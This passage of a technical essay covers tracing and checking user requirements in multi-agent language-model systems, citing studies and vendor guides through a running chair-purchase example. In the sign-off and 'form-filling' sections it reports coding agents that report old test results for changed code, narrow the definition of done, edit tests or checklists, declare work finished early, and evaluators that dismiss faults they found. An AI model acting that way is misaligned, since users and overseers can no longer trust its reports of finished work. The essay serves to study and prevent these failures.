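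*Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) tests a newer model, GPT-5.5. The researchers gave it goals and more concrete work items from nine projects in the Rust programming language, and asked it for the five most relevant messages in the developers' chat. At best, 73% of the messages it chose for goals and 91% of those it chose for work items were valid. That fits the advice to split a request into specific items, although the test was small, with nine projects and one run per setting. The study couldn't measure recall because nobody had a complete list of the true links.

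Hey and Frattini found that programs traced requirements less well when the requirements contained negatives or pronouns, or when one function was spread over several use cases. R7, "Do not contact the suppliers", is a negative, and no passage in the report resembles it. Deciding in advance to check R7 against the log is safer than letting a model search for a match.

Traceability researchers usually prefer high recall, because a person reviewing the links can discard false ones but may never notice a missing one. Alturayeif and colleagues make this assumption and conclude that their method still needs human review. When the links are used to check a user's request, I expect false ones to do more harm.

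If the checker misses a true link between a requirement and the merged result, the row looks empty and someone checks it again, but if it accepts a false link, an unmet requirement looks answered and probably nobody rechecks it.

### Recording links during the work

*ReqToCode* (2026) points out that all these recovery methods, including those that use language models, work after the fact. Agents can instead record the links as they work. In the system by Wei and colleagues, each group of agents that generates part of a design includes one that records which requirement led to which element. For the chairs, each subagent could return its price with "R4" and the words on the supplier's page that mention delivery. The checker would still have to verify the link, since it comes from the agent being checked.

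Specification-driven coding tools, which have an agent write a specification before any code, record links even earlier, in the plan. In the versions released in 2025, Amazon's Kiro lists the numbers of the relevant requirements under each task, and GitHub's Spec Kit has a command that applies the forward and backward passes to the plan instead of the result, reporting requirements without a task and tasks without a requirement.

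Numbered requirements need stable numbers. Song never reuses the number of a retired rule, so old tests and logs still refer to the right rule. If the chair user raised the limit to €55,000, the new requirement would become R8 and R6 would be retired. Supplier B would then be within budget, and the separate numbers would keep readers from confusing verdicts on the two limits.

### Checking the plan before the work starts

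Some systems test whether a plan covers the request before any subagent runs. *Agent-Oriented Planning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) checks that the agents can solve the subtasks, that the subtasks together are complete, and that none is redundant. A language model judge rated 82.2% of GPT-4o's plans complete, compared with 96.9% of those made with the paper's method. Xu and Tai also test the agents in advance by having a model simulate how each would respond to typical inputs.

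These checks are useful because a gap in a plan is easy to fix. A good completeness test would have shown that no task in the original chair plan covered the two-page total. But the test checks only the plan, and the agents may not follow it.

Suppose the orchestrator corrects the plan. Each subagent must now find a price including delivery and write half a page, and the merger must recommend a supplier under €50,000 and keep to two pages. The subagent for B then can't find the delivery charge and reports "€48,500, delivery not confirmed". The merger drops the last three words to save space and recommends B. R4 and R6 fail as before, even though the plan had a task for every requirement. The plan is even weaker evidence for R7, since including the ban in every task doesn't show that the agents obeyed it.

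### Relevance and fulfilment

Research on link recovery largely supports the view that a link shows only that a passage is about a requirement, not that the passage meets it. *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings* (2026) notes that a link's meaning depends on the relation under study. In the Rust study, a link was valid if both items concerned the same objective, activity or technical question.

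In one example from that study, the goal is to improve support for using Rust in the Linux kernel by making the necessary language features stable. The linked message says that the remaining changes are in and that the project builds on "nightly", the version of Rust where developers can use features that aren't stable yet. The message is relevant and reports progress, but it doesn't show that the goal has been met.

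Asking a stricter question helps somewhat. When Alturayeif and colleagues changed "fulfill" to "directly fulfill" in their prompt, precision rose from 38% to 49% and recall stayed at 56%. But a later prompt that also used "directly" led a small Llama model to reject nearly every pair, so the wording needs testing on the model that will use it.

The objection holds for filled cells, which is why there is a separate sign-off, but it is weaker for empty ones. If a careful search of three pages finds no recommendation, R6 has failed and there is nothing left to judge. If the search finds "we recommend supplier B", the checker knows which sentence to judge and which price to look up.

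## Signing off item by item

Sign-off fills in the last column of the trace matrix, one requirement at a time, with the evidence beside each verdict.

### One item from start to finish

In the faulty comparison of chairs, R4 is "prices in euros including delivery". The checker first rereads those words in the user's message, because even a good checklist is a restatement. The checker then opens the final file at the page on supplier B and finds "€48,500", with nothing about delivery. The page cites the supplier's website, where the checker finds a delivery charge of €2,400, so R4 is not met.

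Sign-off does not depend on the subagent's claim to have found the price or on any note from the merger that the comparison is complete. Both may be honest, but they describe the work, and the user's request was about the result.

The checker needs a third verdict, "cannot tell", besides "met" and "not met". If supplier B's website gave no delivery charge, nobody could say whether €48,500 was the full price, and a checker with only two options would have to guess. Prabaker and Wilson (2026) describe a case that called for this verdict in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*. Their agents at Anthropic built a music program, and an evaluator agent tested it by setting the tempo, laying down a melody and building drum tracks. All of that worked, but when people listened to the music, it was poor. The evaluator couldn't judge the music because it couldn't hear.

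OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, a guide to the company's coding agent, suggests a useful form for the record. Each entry gives the claim, how the agent tested it, the evidence, the status and the remaining uncertainty. For R4, that might be:

> Item: R4, "prices in euros including delivery"
> Checked: final file, version 1, and supplier B's website
> Evidence: page 2 gives €48,500; the website adds €2,400 for delivery
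> Verdict: not met
> Remaining uncertainty: the charge may depend on the address

### Repairs that break other items

Fixing one item can change the verdict on another, so each repair needs a list of items to check again.

| Item | What is wrong | Repair | Check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | B's price leaves out delivery | Change €48,500 to €50,900 | R6, which depends on the prices |
| R6 | The recommended supplier is over the limit | Recommend A, at €49,600 | R4 and R5 for supplier A |
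| R3 | The file has three pages | Cut it to two | R1, R2, R4, R5 and R6, any of which could lose text |

It makes sense for the agents to correct the content before the length. If they cut the file first and then add the delivery charge and a new recommendation, it may run over two pages again.

With seven items, the checker can recheck all of them on the final version. That takes much more work when there are hundreds, so the checker can use the trace links to find the items that depend on the changed passages. Either way, the record has to state which version was checked. *Coding behavioral anti-patterns observed from composer2.5 implementation work*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes agents that run their tests, change the code afterwards, and report the old results as if they applied to the new code. The post gives one user's observations and no counts, but the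 same mistake is easy to make with a two-page report.

R7 can't be repaired, so if a subagent has emailed supplier B, the user needs to hear about it before anything else.

### When to stop, and what to tell the user

A workable stopping rule is to deliver the result as complete only when every hard requirement is marked "met" on the same version of the file. If an item fails twice for the same reason, or the budget runs out, the agents should stop and report the item as open. OpenAI's guide similarly warns that reaching a budget limit is not the same as completing the objective. It also advises users to say in advance when the agent should consider itself blocked.

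The limit on retries protects correct answers as well as the budget. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes "over-rejection", where a verifier repeatedly rejects answers that already meet the goal. The agents then keep revising a correct answer and may end up with a wrong one.

When an item stays open, OpenAI suggests reporting what the agent tried, the evidence it gathered, what blocked it and what input would help. Suppose supplier B's delivery charge is nowhere to be found. The user could get this message with the comparison:

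> I recommend supplier A, at €49,600 including delivery. One item is still open. Supplier B quotes €48,500, but its website doesn't list a delivery charge, and you asked me not to contact suppliers. B would be cheaper than A only if delivery costs less than €1,100. If you can get the delivery charge, I'll update the comparison.

This is more useful than "some prices may exclude delivery", since the user can see that the gap matters and what would close it.

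### Three systems that check before they finish

Microsoft's Magentic-One, which Fourney, Bansal and colleagues described in 2024, is an early multi-agent system with a check of this kind. Its orchestrator keeps a task ledger containing known facts, guesses and a plan. After each step, it records in a separate progress ledger whether the request is fully satisfied, whether the agents are repeating themselves, whether they are making progress, and which agent should act next and with what instruction. If the work stalls for too long, the orchestrator revises the facts and the plan.

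Removing the full ledgers lowered the system's performance by 31% on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. The drop reflects everything the ledgers do, including planning, so it is weak evidence of the value of the first question alone. That question also covers the whole request at once, and the agent that wrote the plan is the one that answers it.

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* concerns harnesses, the software that runs a model's sessions and stores its progress between them. In long coding projects, a later session sometimes declared the job done after finding that earlier ones had made progress. To prevent this, Anthropic had the first session turn the user's prompt into a list of features. For a copy of the claude.ai website, that session listed more than 200 features and marked them all as failing.

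As Prabaker and Wilson explain, each later session reads the progress notes, starts the program, and checks that it basically works. It then picks one failing feature, builds it, and tests it in a browser. The session saves the code and marks the feature as passing only if the browser test succeeds.

When every item starts as "failing", an item the agent forgets stays open, whereas on a list of known problems it would look the same as a finished one. The chair checklist could work the same way, with all seven items marked as failing until someone adds evidence.

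But the feature list is a weaker guide to what the user wanted. A user who asks for a copy of a website hasn't asked for 200 specific features, and Wilson says these lists could force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. Nothing in the file shows which items came from the user's own words and which the first session made up.

OpenAI's more recent version lets Codex keep working until it judges that it has met a goal or has used up its token budget (Willison, 2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*). The feature relies mainly on two prompts that the software inserts at the end of a turn. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the text of the goal serves as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria. This is a form of re-anchoring, as long as the goal is in the user's own words. OpenAI also suggests letting Codex draft the goal, in which case the user should compare the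 draft with what they meant.

Before Codex marks a goal complete, the continuation prompt requires an audit that compares the objective with concrete evidence, such as changed files, test results or the finished document. Goal modes in other coding tools use similar prompts that spell out the steps. The agent must restate the objective as deliverables and match every explicit requirement to a piece of evidence, and it must not redefine success as a smaller or easier part of the job.

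Codex can mark a goal complete, but only the user or the system can pause it, clear it or record that the budget has run out. Vaughan (2026) adds in *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* that the prompt shows the model the time and tokens used and the tokens remaining, so it can wrap up before they run out. But an agent short of tokens also has a reason to finish quickly. The separate budget status is useful because it lets the agent stop without claiming success.

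### One verdict or seven

Magentic-One's single question takes less work than seven separate ones, and the evidence that separate questions give better verdicts is mixed. Cook and colleagues' 2024 study of TICK found modest gains from using checklists. A model's judgements exactly matched people's preferences 46.4% of the time when it scored an answer directly, and 52.2% when it used a checklist. Giving the checklists to human judges raised their agreement with one another from 0.194 to 0.256, where 1 is perfect agreement.

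Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues tested this more broadly in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025), with six ways of generating checklists and judges of eight sizes. Using a checklist for only some of the questions tended to help when the judges compared two answers, but the benefit was less consistent when they scored a single answer. This is less encouraging for sign-off, where a checker usually has only one merged result to judge.

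The quality of the list probably explains much of this, since the judges in *RubricBench* agreed with people far more often when they used human-written lists than when they used their own.

All three studies also measure a judge's agreement with people's preferences or scores. A person may prefer the better-written of two chair comparisons even if it runs to three pages. Signing off is the narrower task of checking each item in the request, and a judge could be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

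Keeping the items separate makes repairs easier, even if the verdicts are no more accurate. An agent can tell what to repair from "R4 not met, because B's price leaves out €2,400", but not from "Request not satisfied". A result can meet all seven items and still make no sense as a whole, so it is worth adding an overall question as an eighth item.

### Looking for something that isn't there

Separate items also help because models are bad at noticing omissions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with some parts removed, and asked which parts were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub, averaging about 5,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, reached an F1 score of only 69.6% on this task, which a short program could do perfectly.

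The researchers think this happens because a model's attention mechanism works by matching against pieces of text, and a gap leaves nothing to match. Scores rose considerably when they marked each place where they had removed something, which supports this explanation. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may well do much better.

To answer "Is anything missing from this comparison?" for the chairs, the checker has to work out what should be there and then notice that it isn't. The question "Where does the comparison give supplier B's price including delivery?" specifies what to look for, and the item fails if the checker finds no such passage.

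The main risk then is a near match, where a phrase such as "delivery within three weeks" contains the right word but not the information requested. Requiring the checker to quote the passage helps, because an ordinary program can confirm that the quotation occurs in the file. Deciding whether the quotation answers the item still takes judgement.

None of this helps with a requirement that never got onto the list. For that one, the checker is back to searching for absence.

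### What the errors add up to

A checker can mistakenly reject an item that is met (a false alarm) or accept one that isn't (a false pass). The rates below are assumptions chosen to show how the errors combine.

Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 5% of the items that are met, and each error is independent of the others. The chance that a flawless chair comparison gets through all seven items is 0.95 multiplied by itself seven times:

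> chance of sending back a flawless result = 1 − 0.95⁷ = 0.30

So the agents would have to redo about 30% of flawless comparisons. That share would be much higher for longer lists. One of Anthropic's later harnesses used 27 criteria for a single part of a program, and the feature list had more than 200 items.

| Items | 5% false alarms per item | 1% false alarms per item |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30% | 7% |
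| 27 | 75% | 24% |
| 200 | almost 100% | 87% |

To send back only 5% of flawless results with seven items, the checker would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.7% per item.

Now take a requirement that the result doesn't meet. The checklist has to include it, and the judge has to notice the failure. If extraction finds 85% of the requirements and the judge catches 80% of the unmet ones on the list:

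> share of unmet requirements caught = 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

The other 32% reach the user. Improving the judge alone can't raise the total above 85%, because a judge can only reject items on the list.

Adding a second checker reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the second checker has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. If an item fails only when both reject it, the share of flawless comparisons sent back falls from 30% to under 2%, but the share of unmet requirements caught also falls, from 68% to 54%. If one rejection is enough, the checkers catch 82% of unmet requirements but send back 51% of flawless comparisons. The stricter rule is worth the trouble for R7, where a miss could be serious, but probably not for a missing source.

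The reliability of a single "not met" verdict depends on how often the agents fail. If 10% of items are really unmet, the judge correctly rejects 8 of every 100 items and wrongly rejects 4.5, so most rejections are right. If only 2% are unmet, it correctly rejects 1.6 and wrongly rejects 4.9, so three out of four rejections are false alarms. A checker that was useful with a weak model can therefore produce mostly false alarms with a stronger one, even if its error rates stay the same.

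All of this assumes independent errors, which is doubtful when one model writes the list, does the work and judges the result. Dependence may reduce false alarms, though. If the judge wrongly rejected either every item in a flawless comparison or none of them, it would send back only 5% of flawless comparisons instead of 30%.

Unmet requirements are harder to catch when the list and the work have the same omissions. Suppose that extraction misses 15 of 100 requirements and the agents fail to meet 10. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, one or two of the ten unmet requirements will be missing from the list. But if the model overlooks a phrase while writing the list, it will probably overlook it while working too. If five of the ten are missing from the list, the share of unmet requirements caught drops from 68% to 40%. If the judge also shares the worker's misreadings and catches only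 60% of the unmet requirements on the list, the share drops to 30%.

### How sign-off turns into form-filling

The most obvious way to turn sign-off into a formality is to let the worker judge its own work. In experiments with harnesses for building applications, Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own output confidently even when a person would call it mediocre. The company therefore added a separate evaluator agent. Before each stage, the evaluator and the agent writing the code agreed on what "done" would mean. Afterwards, the evaluator used the program as a customer would, and the stage failed if any criterion fell below a fixed threshold.

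Using a separate evaluator didn't solve the problem by itself. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. Anthropic's engineer read the logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with, and changed the evaluator's instructions. After several rounds, the evaluator's verdicts became reasonable, though it still missed some bugs in less visible features. He thinks making a separate evaluator sceptical is much easier than making an agent critical of its own work.

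There is little measured evidence for this. Anthropic gave the same one-sentence prompt for a video game maker to a single agent and to the full system. The single agent's game didn't respond to the keyboard, while the full system's game was playable but cost more than 20 times as much. But the full system also had a planner that expanded the prompt into 16 features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect. With a newer model, Opus 4.6, the evaluator became unnecessary for tasks the model could do reliably alone, as expected from the arithmetic on rare failures.

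Shen and colleagues report a more controlled result for a related role, a supervisor that watches the work and intervenes while it is under way. The supervisor made a five-role multi-agent system worse at search tasks until it received special training, after which it raised performance by 5.34 points. Adding a second agent therefore doesn't always help, and one that is simply told to be strict may do more harm than good.

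Agents can also change the items to fit their work. The Cursor forum post describes agents that fail a test and then narrow the definition of done until they pass. Anthropic's team stores its feature list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models are less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text. Anthropic also advises developers to tell the model that it is "unacceptable to remove or edit tests", and according to a summary on the website Seven Mental, the coding agents may change only the field that records whether a feature passes. An agent can ignore these instructions. A read-only file, like the one for the chair checklist, gives stronger protection, as does a program that compares the list with the saved original before anyone reads the verdicts.

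An item may be easy to satisfy even if nobody has edited its wording. Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) notes that the model is often the first to spot the easy ways out of a goal. Before a run, the security firm therefore asks Codex how a lazy model might meet the criteria, and closes those gaps. For R5, "cite a source for each", a lazy answer would be a link to each supplier's home page. A better item would keep the user's words but require a link to the page that states the price.

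Some evidence comes from the worker's own account. A complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*, describes how tests that Codex wrote against simulated data passed while the corresponding real request failed. This is one user's experience, but the mechanism is clear enough, since the same agent supplied both the assumptions and the tests of them.

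Trail of Bits had a simpler version of this problem. Codex tended not to read a whole code base, even when told to. The firm wrote a tool, aicov, that records which lines Codex has read. Asking Codex whether it had read everything would have produced another claim to check. For R7, the log of outgoing messages serves the same purpose, provided that the software writes the log and the agents can't write to it.

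A good test for any piece of evidence, from the Cursor post, is whether it would look the same if the claim were false. "Subagent B reports that it found the price" fails this test, as do three citations if the item concerns delivery. A passage on supplier B's website that gives the delivery charge passes.

Even with all these precautions, a checker can use the language of the checklist without looking hard at the work. Giving it work with known faults can reveal this. For example, someone could change a correct chair comparison so that one price leaves out delivery, or so that the recommended supplier is over the limit, and see whether the checker notices. If it catches 16 of 20 planted faults, its estimated detection rate is 80%, although with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Running it on results that people have already confirmed as correct gives an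 estimate of its false-alarm rate. Planted faults are usually cruder than real ones, so the detection rate for real faults is likely to be lower.

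## Whether tracing raises the share of requests met

The error rates in the previous section were assumptions. Testing whether tracing works in practice means adding it to a whole system and counting how many requests the system then meets. No published test seems to cover all four steps together, so the evidence comes from systems that add one or two of them.

### How much failure comes from poor checking

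In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked with six expert annotators to study logs of seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. The annotators described the failures they found, grouped them into types, and adjusted the definitions until people labelling the same logs independently mostly agreed.

Three of the failure types concern the end of a run. Agents stopped too early in 6.2% of the labelled failures, skipped or cut short verification in 8.2%, and verified incorrectly in 9.1%. That adds up to 23.5%, so most failures came from how the system was set up or how the agents worked together. A good final check might catch some of those as well. But verification failures were also common in successful runs, so a labelled failure didn't necessarily cause the task to fail.

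The researchers then tried to repair ChatDev, a system whose agents play the roles in a small software company. The original version succeeded at 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%). Clearer role instructions raised this to 11 (34.4%), and a version with a check against the high-level objective reached 13 (40.6%).

A gain of five tasks is weak evidence that the check helps. If the check broke none of the eight programs that already worked, five changes would still all go the same way about 6% of the time even if it made no difference. The new version also let the agents send work back for further rounds, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

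Cemri and colleagues also added a verifier agent to AG2, another multi-agent framework, and tested it on maths problems. With GPT-4, accuracy did not change significantly.

### A list of requirements that code can check

In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of tracing itself. They generated 48 small office requests, each with three settings to decide. Each request mixes two mandatory requirements with several preferences, some background remarks and a rule from a withdrawn draft.

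In one request about IT access, granting admin rights requires a security review, and a security review rules out VPN access for the vendor. The team wants admin rights, VPN access and no review, which the rules don't allow. One subagent decides the admin rights and the review, and another decides the VPN access, so the rule linking the review to the VPN is a cross-branch requirement.

Only the orchestrator reads the request. In the versions without a check, it passes on free text or a structured list, and the merger's decision takes effect at once. In the manifest version, the orchestrator copies each requirement word for word and adds a condition that a program can test, such as "if review = 1, then VPN = 0". Code discards any item whose quotation isn't in the request, then tests the merger's decision against the remaining items. If the decision fails, the merger can repair it once. If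 it fails again, the system does nothing.

One version also digitally signs the list. The signature reliably reveals tampering between agents, but not whether the orchestrator listed the right requirements. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, a small model, in the runs where nobody interfered. A wrong decision breaks at least one of the two requirements.

| Handoff and check | Right decision | Wrong decision | No decision |
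|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, no check | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Structured text, no check | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Structured text, checked by a language model | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| Manifest, checked by code | 47.9% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| Signed manifest, checked by code | 43.8% | 14.6% | 41.7% |
| Signed manifest with a perfect list | 60.4% | 0% | 39.6% |

With structured text, the system got 21 of the 48 requests right and 27 wrong. With the signed manifest, it again got 21 right, but it got 7 wrong and made no decision on the other 20. The drop in wrong decisions equals the number of requests it left undecided.

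The manifest did not improve the merger's first decision. With the unsigned version, that decision broke a requirement in 31 of the 48 runs, compared with 27 for structured text. The repair round then corrected at least six of those 31 runs, bringing the final count of right decisions to 23.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test but had a model shorten each handoff to at most 120 words, much as compaction might. Wrong decisions rose from 62.5% to 75.0% with free text but stayed at 56.2% with structured text and 14.6% with the signed manifest. Shortening seems to damage a list less than prose, at least when the model is told to keep the list's format, as it was here. Across both conditions, the unsigned manifest produced 1 percentage point more right decisions than structured text. The 95% confidence interval runs from 17 points fewer to 19 points more, so the experiment could easily have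 missed a sizeable gain or loss.

### Fewer wrong results, more right ones, or knowing which is which

A claim that checking makes a system "more reliable" could mean any of three things:

- Fewer wrong results reach the user. With Qwen3-8B, the signed manifest cut these from 56.2% of requests to 14.6%.
- More right results reach the user. Here the signed manifest changed nothing, and the figure stayed at 43.8%.
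- The user has a better idea of which results are right. Of the decisions that took effect, 44% were right with structured text and 75% with the signed manifest (21 of 28).

Tracing raises the share of requests met only when the agents correct the faulty output. A checker that withholds a faulty chair comparison saves the user from an order €900 over the spending limit, but the user still has no comparison. If the checker sends it back and the agents return a two-page version recommending supplier A, the request is met.

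Whether a refusal is useful depends on what happens next. It is useful when agents grant admin rights, because a wrong decision can do lasting damage and a person can usually settle the matter in a few minutes. But a buyer who needs the chair comparison for a meeting tomorrow might prefer a flawed one, with its faults marked, to a refusal.

ChatDev's result belongs to the second kind, since the researchers counted working programs. Its modest gain is therefore more relevant here than the much larger drop in wrong decisions with the manifest.

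### Errors in the list

Measured against the true requirements, Qwen3-8B's manifests had 85.1% recall and 70.4% precision, and 80.9% of them had the correct cross-branch requirement. The model's most common mistake was listing a preference as mandatory, which accounted for 54 of the 139 items that passed the code's checks.

This kind of mistake can make the system refuse a request that it could have met. For example, if the orchestrator lists both "prefers admin rights" and "prefers no security review" as mandatory, no decision can satisfy the manifest, because admin rights require a review.

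To measure the effect of these errors, the researchers replaced the orchestrator's list with the true requirements. Wrong decisions fell to zero, which was almost guaranteed because the code was then testing exactly the conditions that defined a right decision. Right decisions rose to 60.4%, so the errors in the list had been preventing the system from meeting some requests it was able to meet. The other 39.6% of runs still ended without a decision, so this model often couldn't satisfy both requirements even when they were stated correctly and it had a chance to repair its decision.

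The checker in this experiment never received the user's request. In one version, code compared the decision with the manifest. In another, a language model was given only the handoff and the decision. Neither could detect a requirement that the orchestrator had left out. The quotation test does use the request, but it catches invented items, not omissions. The experiment therefore tests a weaker form of sign-off than one in which the checker starts from the user's own words. MasDrift's monitor is closer to that stronger form because its rules came directly from the original request, though it measured unauthorised actions, not the quality of the result.

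Chen and colleagues later tested a way to catch omissions before the work begins. A program searches the request for words such as "must", "only" and "never", and stops if a sentence containing one has no valid item in the manifest. It also rejects any item marked as mandatory if its quotation contains no such word. They applied it to recorded runs of three models, including 120 without interference. It would have prevented 16 of the 17 wrong decisions, but also 5 right ones.

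This is encouraging evidence for comparing the checklist with the message phrase by phrase. However, the researchers designed the program after seeing earlier results, and their generated requests use a small set of sentence patterns. Real users' wording varies more. The chair request contains "prices in euros including delivery", which is a hard requirement but uses none of those words. Such a program might not sign a good checklist for that request.

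### Models that did better without the manifest

The researchers ran 36 of the requests with two other models. Again, these are the runs where nobody interfered.

| Model | Handoff and check | Right decision | Wrong decision | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Structured text, no check | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Structured text, checked by a language model | 100% | 0% | 0% |
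| gpt-oss-20b | Signed manifest, checked by code | 63.9% | 11.1% | 25.0% |
| gemma-4-12b | Structured text, no check | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0% |
| gemma-4-12b | Structured text, checked by a language model | 91.7% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| gemma-4-12b | Signed manifest, checked by code | 77.8% | 16.7% | 5.6% |

Both models made more wrong decisions with the manifest than with plain structured text, but the difference was only three requests for each model, and Chen and colleagues did not test it for significance. The evidence for a drop in right decisions is stronger. Across all three models, the unsigned manifest produced 14.8 points fewer right decisions than structured text, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 25.9.

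Part of that loss has little to do with tracing. In 8 of its 36 runs, gpt-oss-20b produced no usable manifest because the code either rejected every item or couldn't parse the output. A better format might fix most of these cases. The extra wrong decisions are more worrying, because the researchers attribute gpt-oss-20b's to the checker enforcing items that the orchestrator had extracted incorrectly. Such an item could push the merger from a right answer towards a wrong one.

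This is consistent with the earlier calculation that a checker's rejections are mostly false alarms when the agents rarely fail. A system that already gets 97% of requests right has little to gain from a list with mistakes in it. In a small trial with GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, structured text led to 12 correct decisions out of 12, while the manifest version led to one wrong decision.

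With Qwen3-8B, the language-model checker prevented many wrong decisions but also lowered the share of right ones from 43.8% to 35.4%. On 28 correct first decisions, its false-alarm rate was 42.9 percentage points higher than the code's. The code also caught more of the 61 wrong first decisions from the study's other conditions, 78.7% compared with the model's 59.0%.

With gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, however, the language-model checker gave the best results in the table. It prevented one wrong decision with each model and no right ones. A difference of one request per model is too small to prove that the checker helped, but the comparison suggests that a strict program's usefulness is limited by the conditions it receives, while a capable model may be able to work from ordinary text.

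The task was also unusually easy for code because every requirement was a formula over three whole numbers, and many requirements in real requests aren't. The researchers did not test flagship models, which might extract better lists and need them less.

### Sending research agents back to try again

Research agents' outcomes are easier to test because many benchmark questions have a single known answer. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents DeepVerifier, which checks an agent's answer and prompts the agent to try again if it finds a problem.

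DeepVerifier first summarises each step of an agent's work and compares the summary with 13 common kinds of failure, such as relying on the wrong source or drawing a conclusion too early. It then writes up to three questions about the suspicious points, such as whether a source supports a claim. A second agent looks up the answers, and a judge scores the original answer from 1 to 4. If the score is 1 or 2, the first agent receives advice and tries again.

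The researchers tested this on 165 questions from GAIA, using an agent that ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Accuracy rose from about 52% to a peak of 60.1% in the fourth round and was about 59% after ten rounds. The 59% figure is safer to quote because the researchers identified the best round knowing the correct answers. Nearly all the benefit came from questions that required web browsing, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points after ten rounds, compared with 1.4 points on the rest.

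Other gains were smaller or less steady. With GPT-4.1, accuracy on GAIA rose from 29.5% to 31.9% after ten rounds. On XBench-DeepSearch, a set of search questions in Chinese, accuracy with Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 41% to 47% after two rounds, fell back to 41% after the third, and ended at 44%. On BrowseComp, where the answers are very hard to find, it rose from 5% to 9%.

The verifier's own mistakes help to explain why accuracy stopped rising. On the web questions, 75% of its rejections were correct, and it caught 71% of the wrong answers. Together with its overall accuracy, those rates fit a set of 90 answers:

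| | Verifier accepted | Verifier rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 38 | 10 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 30 |

One in four rejections therefore sent back a correct answer, which the agent could then replace with a wrong one. In the first few rounds, corrections outnumbered these losses. Later, fewer errors remained that the agent could fix, but the verifier kept rejecting correct answers.

The verifier's verdicts help separate right answers from wrong ones even without a second attempt. Of all 90 answers, 53% were right, compared with 76% of those the verifier accepted. If the system had withheld the rejected answers, the user would have received 30 fewer wrong answers and 10 fewer right ones. The number of right answers rose because of the second attempt.

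Wan and colleagues also tried two simpler verifiers. A judge that didn't look anything up rejected only 14% of the wrong answers, though it never rejected a right one. An agent that could search but had no specific questions to answer rejected 48% of them. It tended to solve the whole problem again, so it could make the same errors as the original agent. This supports checking one specific claim at a time.

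DeepVerifier is weaker evidence for tracing because its questions come from a list of typical research failures, not from the user's request. A chair comparison with three well-sourced prices could pass every question and still run to three pages when the user wanted something shorter. GAIA also marks each answer only as right or wrong, so its scores don't show whether an agent met six of seven requirements.

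A supervisor can also check an agent's work before the end. Shen and colleagues, whose untrained supervisor made a multi-agent system worse, also tested supervisors that watched a single agent and could see the overall goal at every step. Across seven sets of questions, an untrained supervisor raised performance by 1.84 points and a trained one by 6.66, with an average of less than one intervention per task. When the researchers let the trained supervisor intervene as often as possible, the gain reached 17.11 points. In this test, keeping the goal in view helped the agent get more answers right, but most of the benefit depended on training the supervisor.

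### Tokens, time and abandoned work

In the runs with Qwen3-8B and no interference, structured text used about 8,500 tokens per request. The unsigned manifest used 10,400, or 22% more, and the language-model checker brought the total to 13,000. The code that compares a decision with the manifest takes microseconds. The extra tokens come from including the manifest in every later prompt and from the repair rounds.

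Dividing by the share of right decisions gives the cost of a request that the system actually met:

> tokens per right decision = tokens per request ÷ share of requests decided correctly

| Handoff and check | Tokens per request | Tokens per right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Structured text, no check | 8,500 | about 19,400 |
| Manifest, checked by code | 10,400 | about 21,700 |
| Structured text, checked by a language model | 13,000 | about 36,700 |

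On this measure, the manifest costs about 12% more than no check, while the language-model checker costs nearly twice as much. Across all the study's conditions, the models ran for an average of 10.7 seconds per request with structured text, 12.2 with the language-model checker and 15.3 with the unsigned manifest.

Abandoned work can easily use up people's time as well as tokens. With the signed manifest, Qwen3-8B left 20 of the 48 requests undecided, and someone has to deal with those. If each one takes ten minutes, and a wrong decision takes an hour to find and undo, replacing 20 wrong decisions with 20 refusals would save 1,000 minutes. If a wrong decision took only five minutes to find and undo, the same change would add 100 minutes of work.

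For gemma-4-12b, the signed manifest did worse than structured text, at least on these 36 requests, however little a refusal counts against it. The manifest led to five fewer right decisions, three more wrong ones and two refusals.

In long research jobs, each retry uses many tokens. The runs that Wan and colleagues used to compile their list of failures averaged 8.2 million tokens each. DeepVerifier is limited to three questions and stops as soon as it accepts an answer, which keeps its own token use down, but a rejection can set off another long search. The researchers suggest stopping after three or four rounds, because most of the gains come by then.

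## Requirements the user never stated

Suppose the agents repair the chair comparison. It now fits on two pages, gives every price with delivery and recommends supplier A at €49,600, and a careful checker passes all seven items. But A quotes its price without VAT, while B and C include it. At a VAT rate of 20%, the real comparison is:

| Supplier | Price in the comparison | Without VAT | With VAT |
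|---|---|---|---|
| A | €49,600 | €49,600 | €59,520 |
| B | €50,900 | €42,417 | €50,900 |
| C | €51,200 | €42,667 | €51,200 |

Supplier A is the most expensive with or without VAT. If the €50,000 limit includes VAT, no supplier meets it, and if it excludes VAT, all three do. A also has only 80 of the chairs in stock, and the other 120 will take five months.

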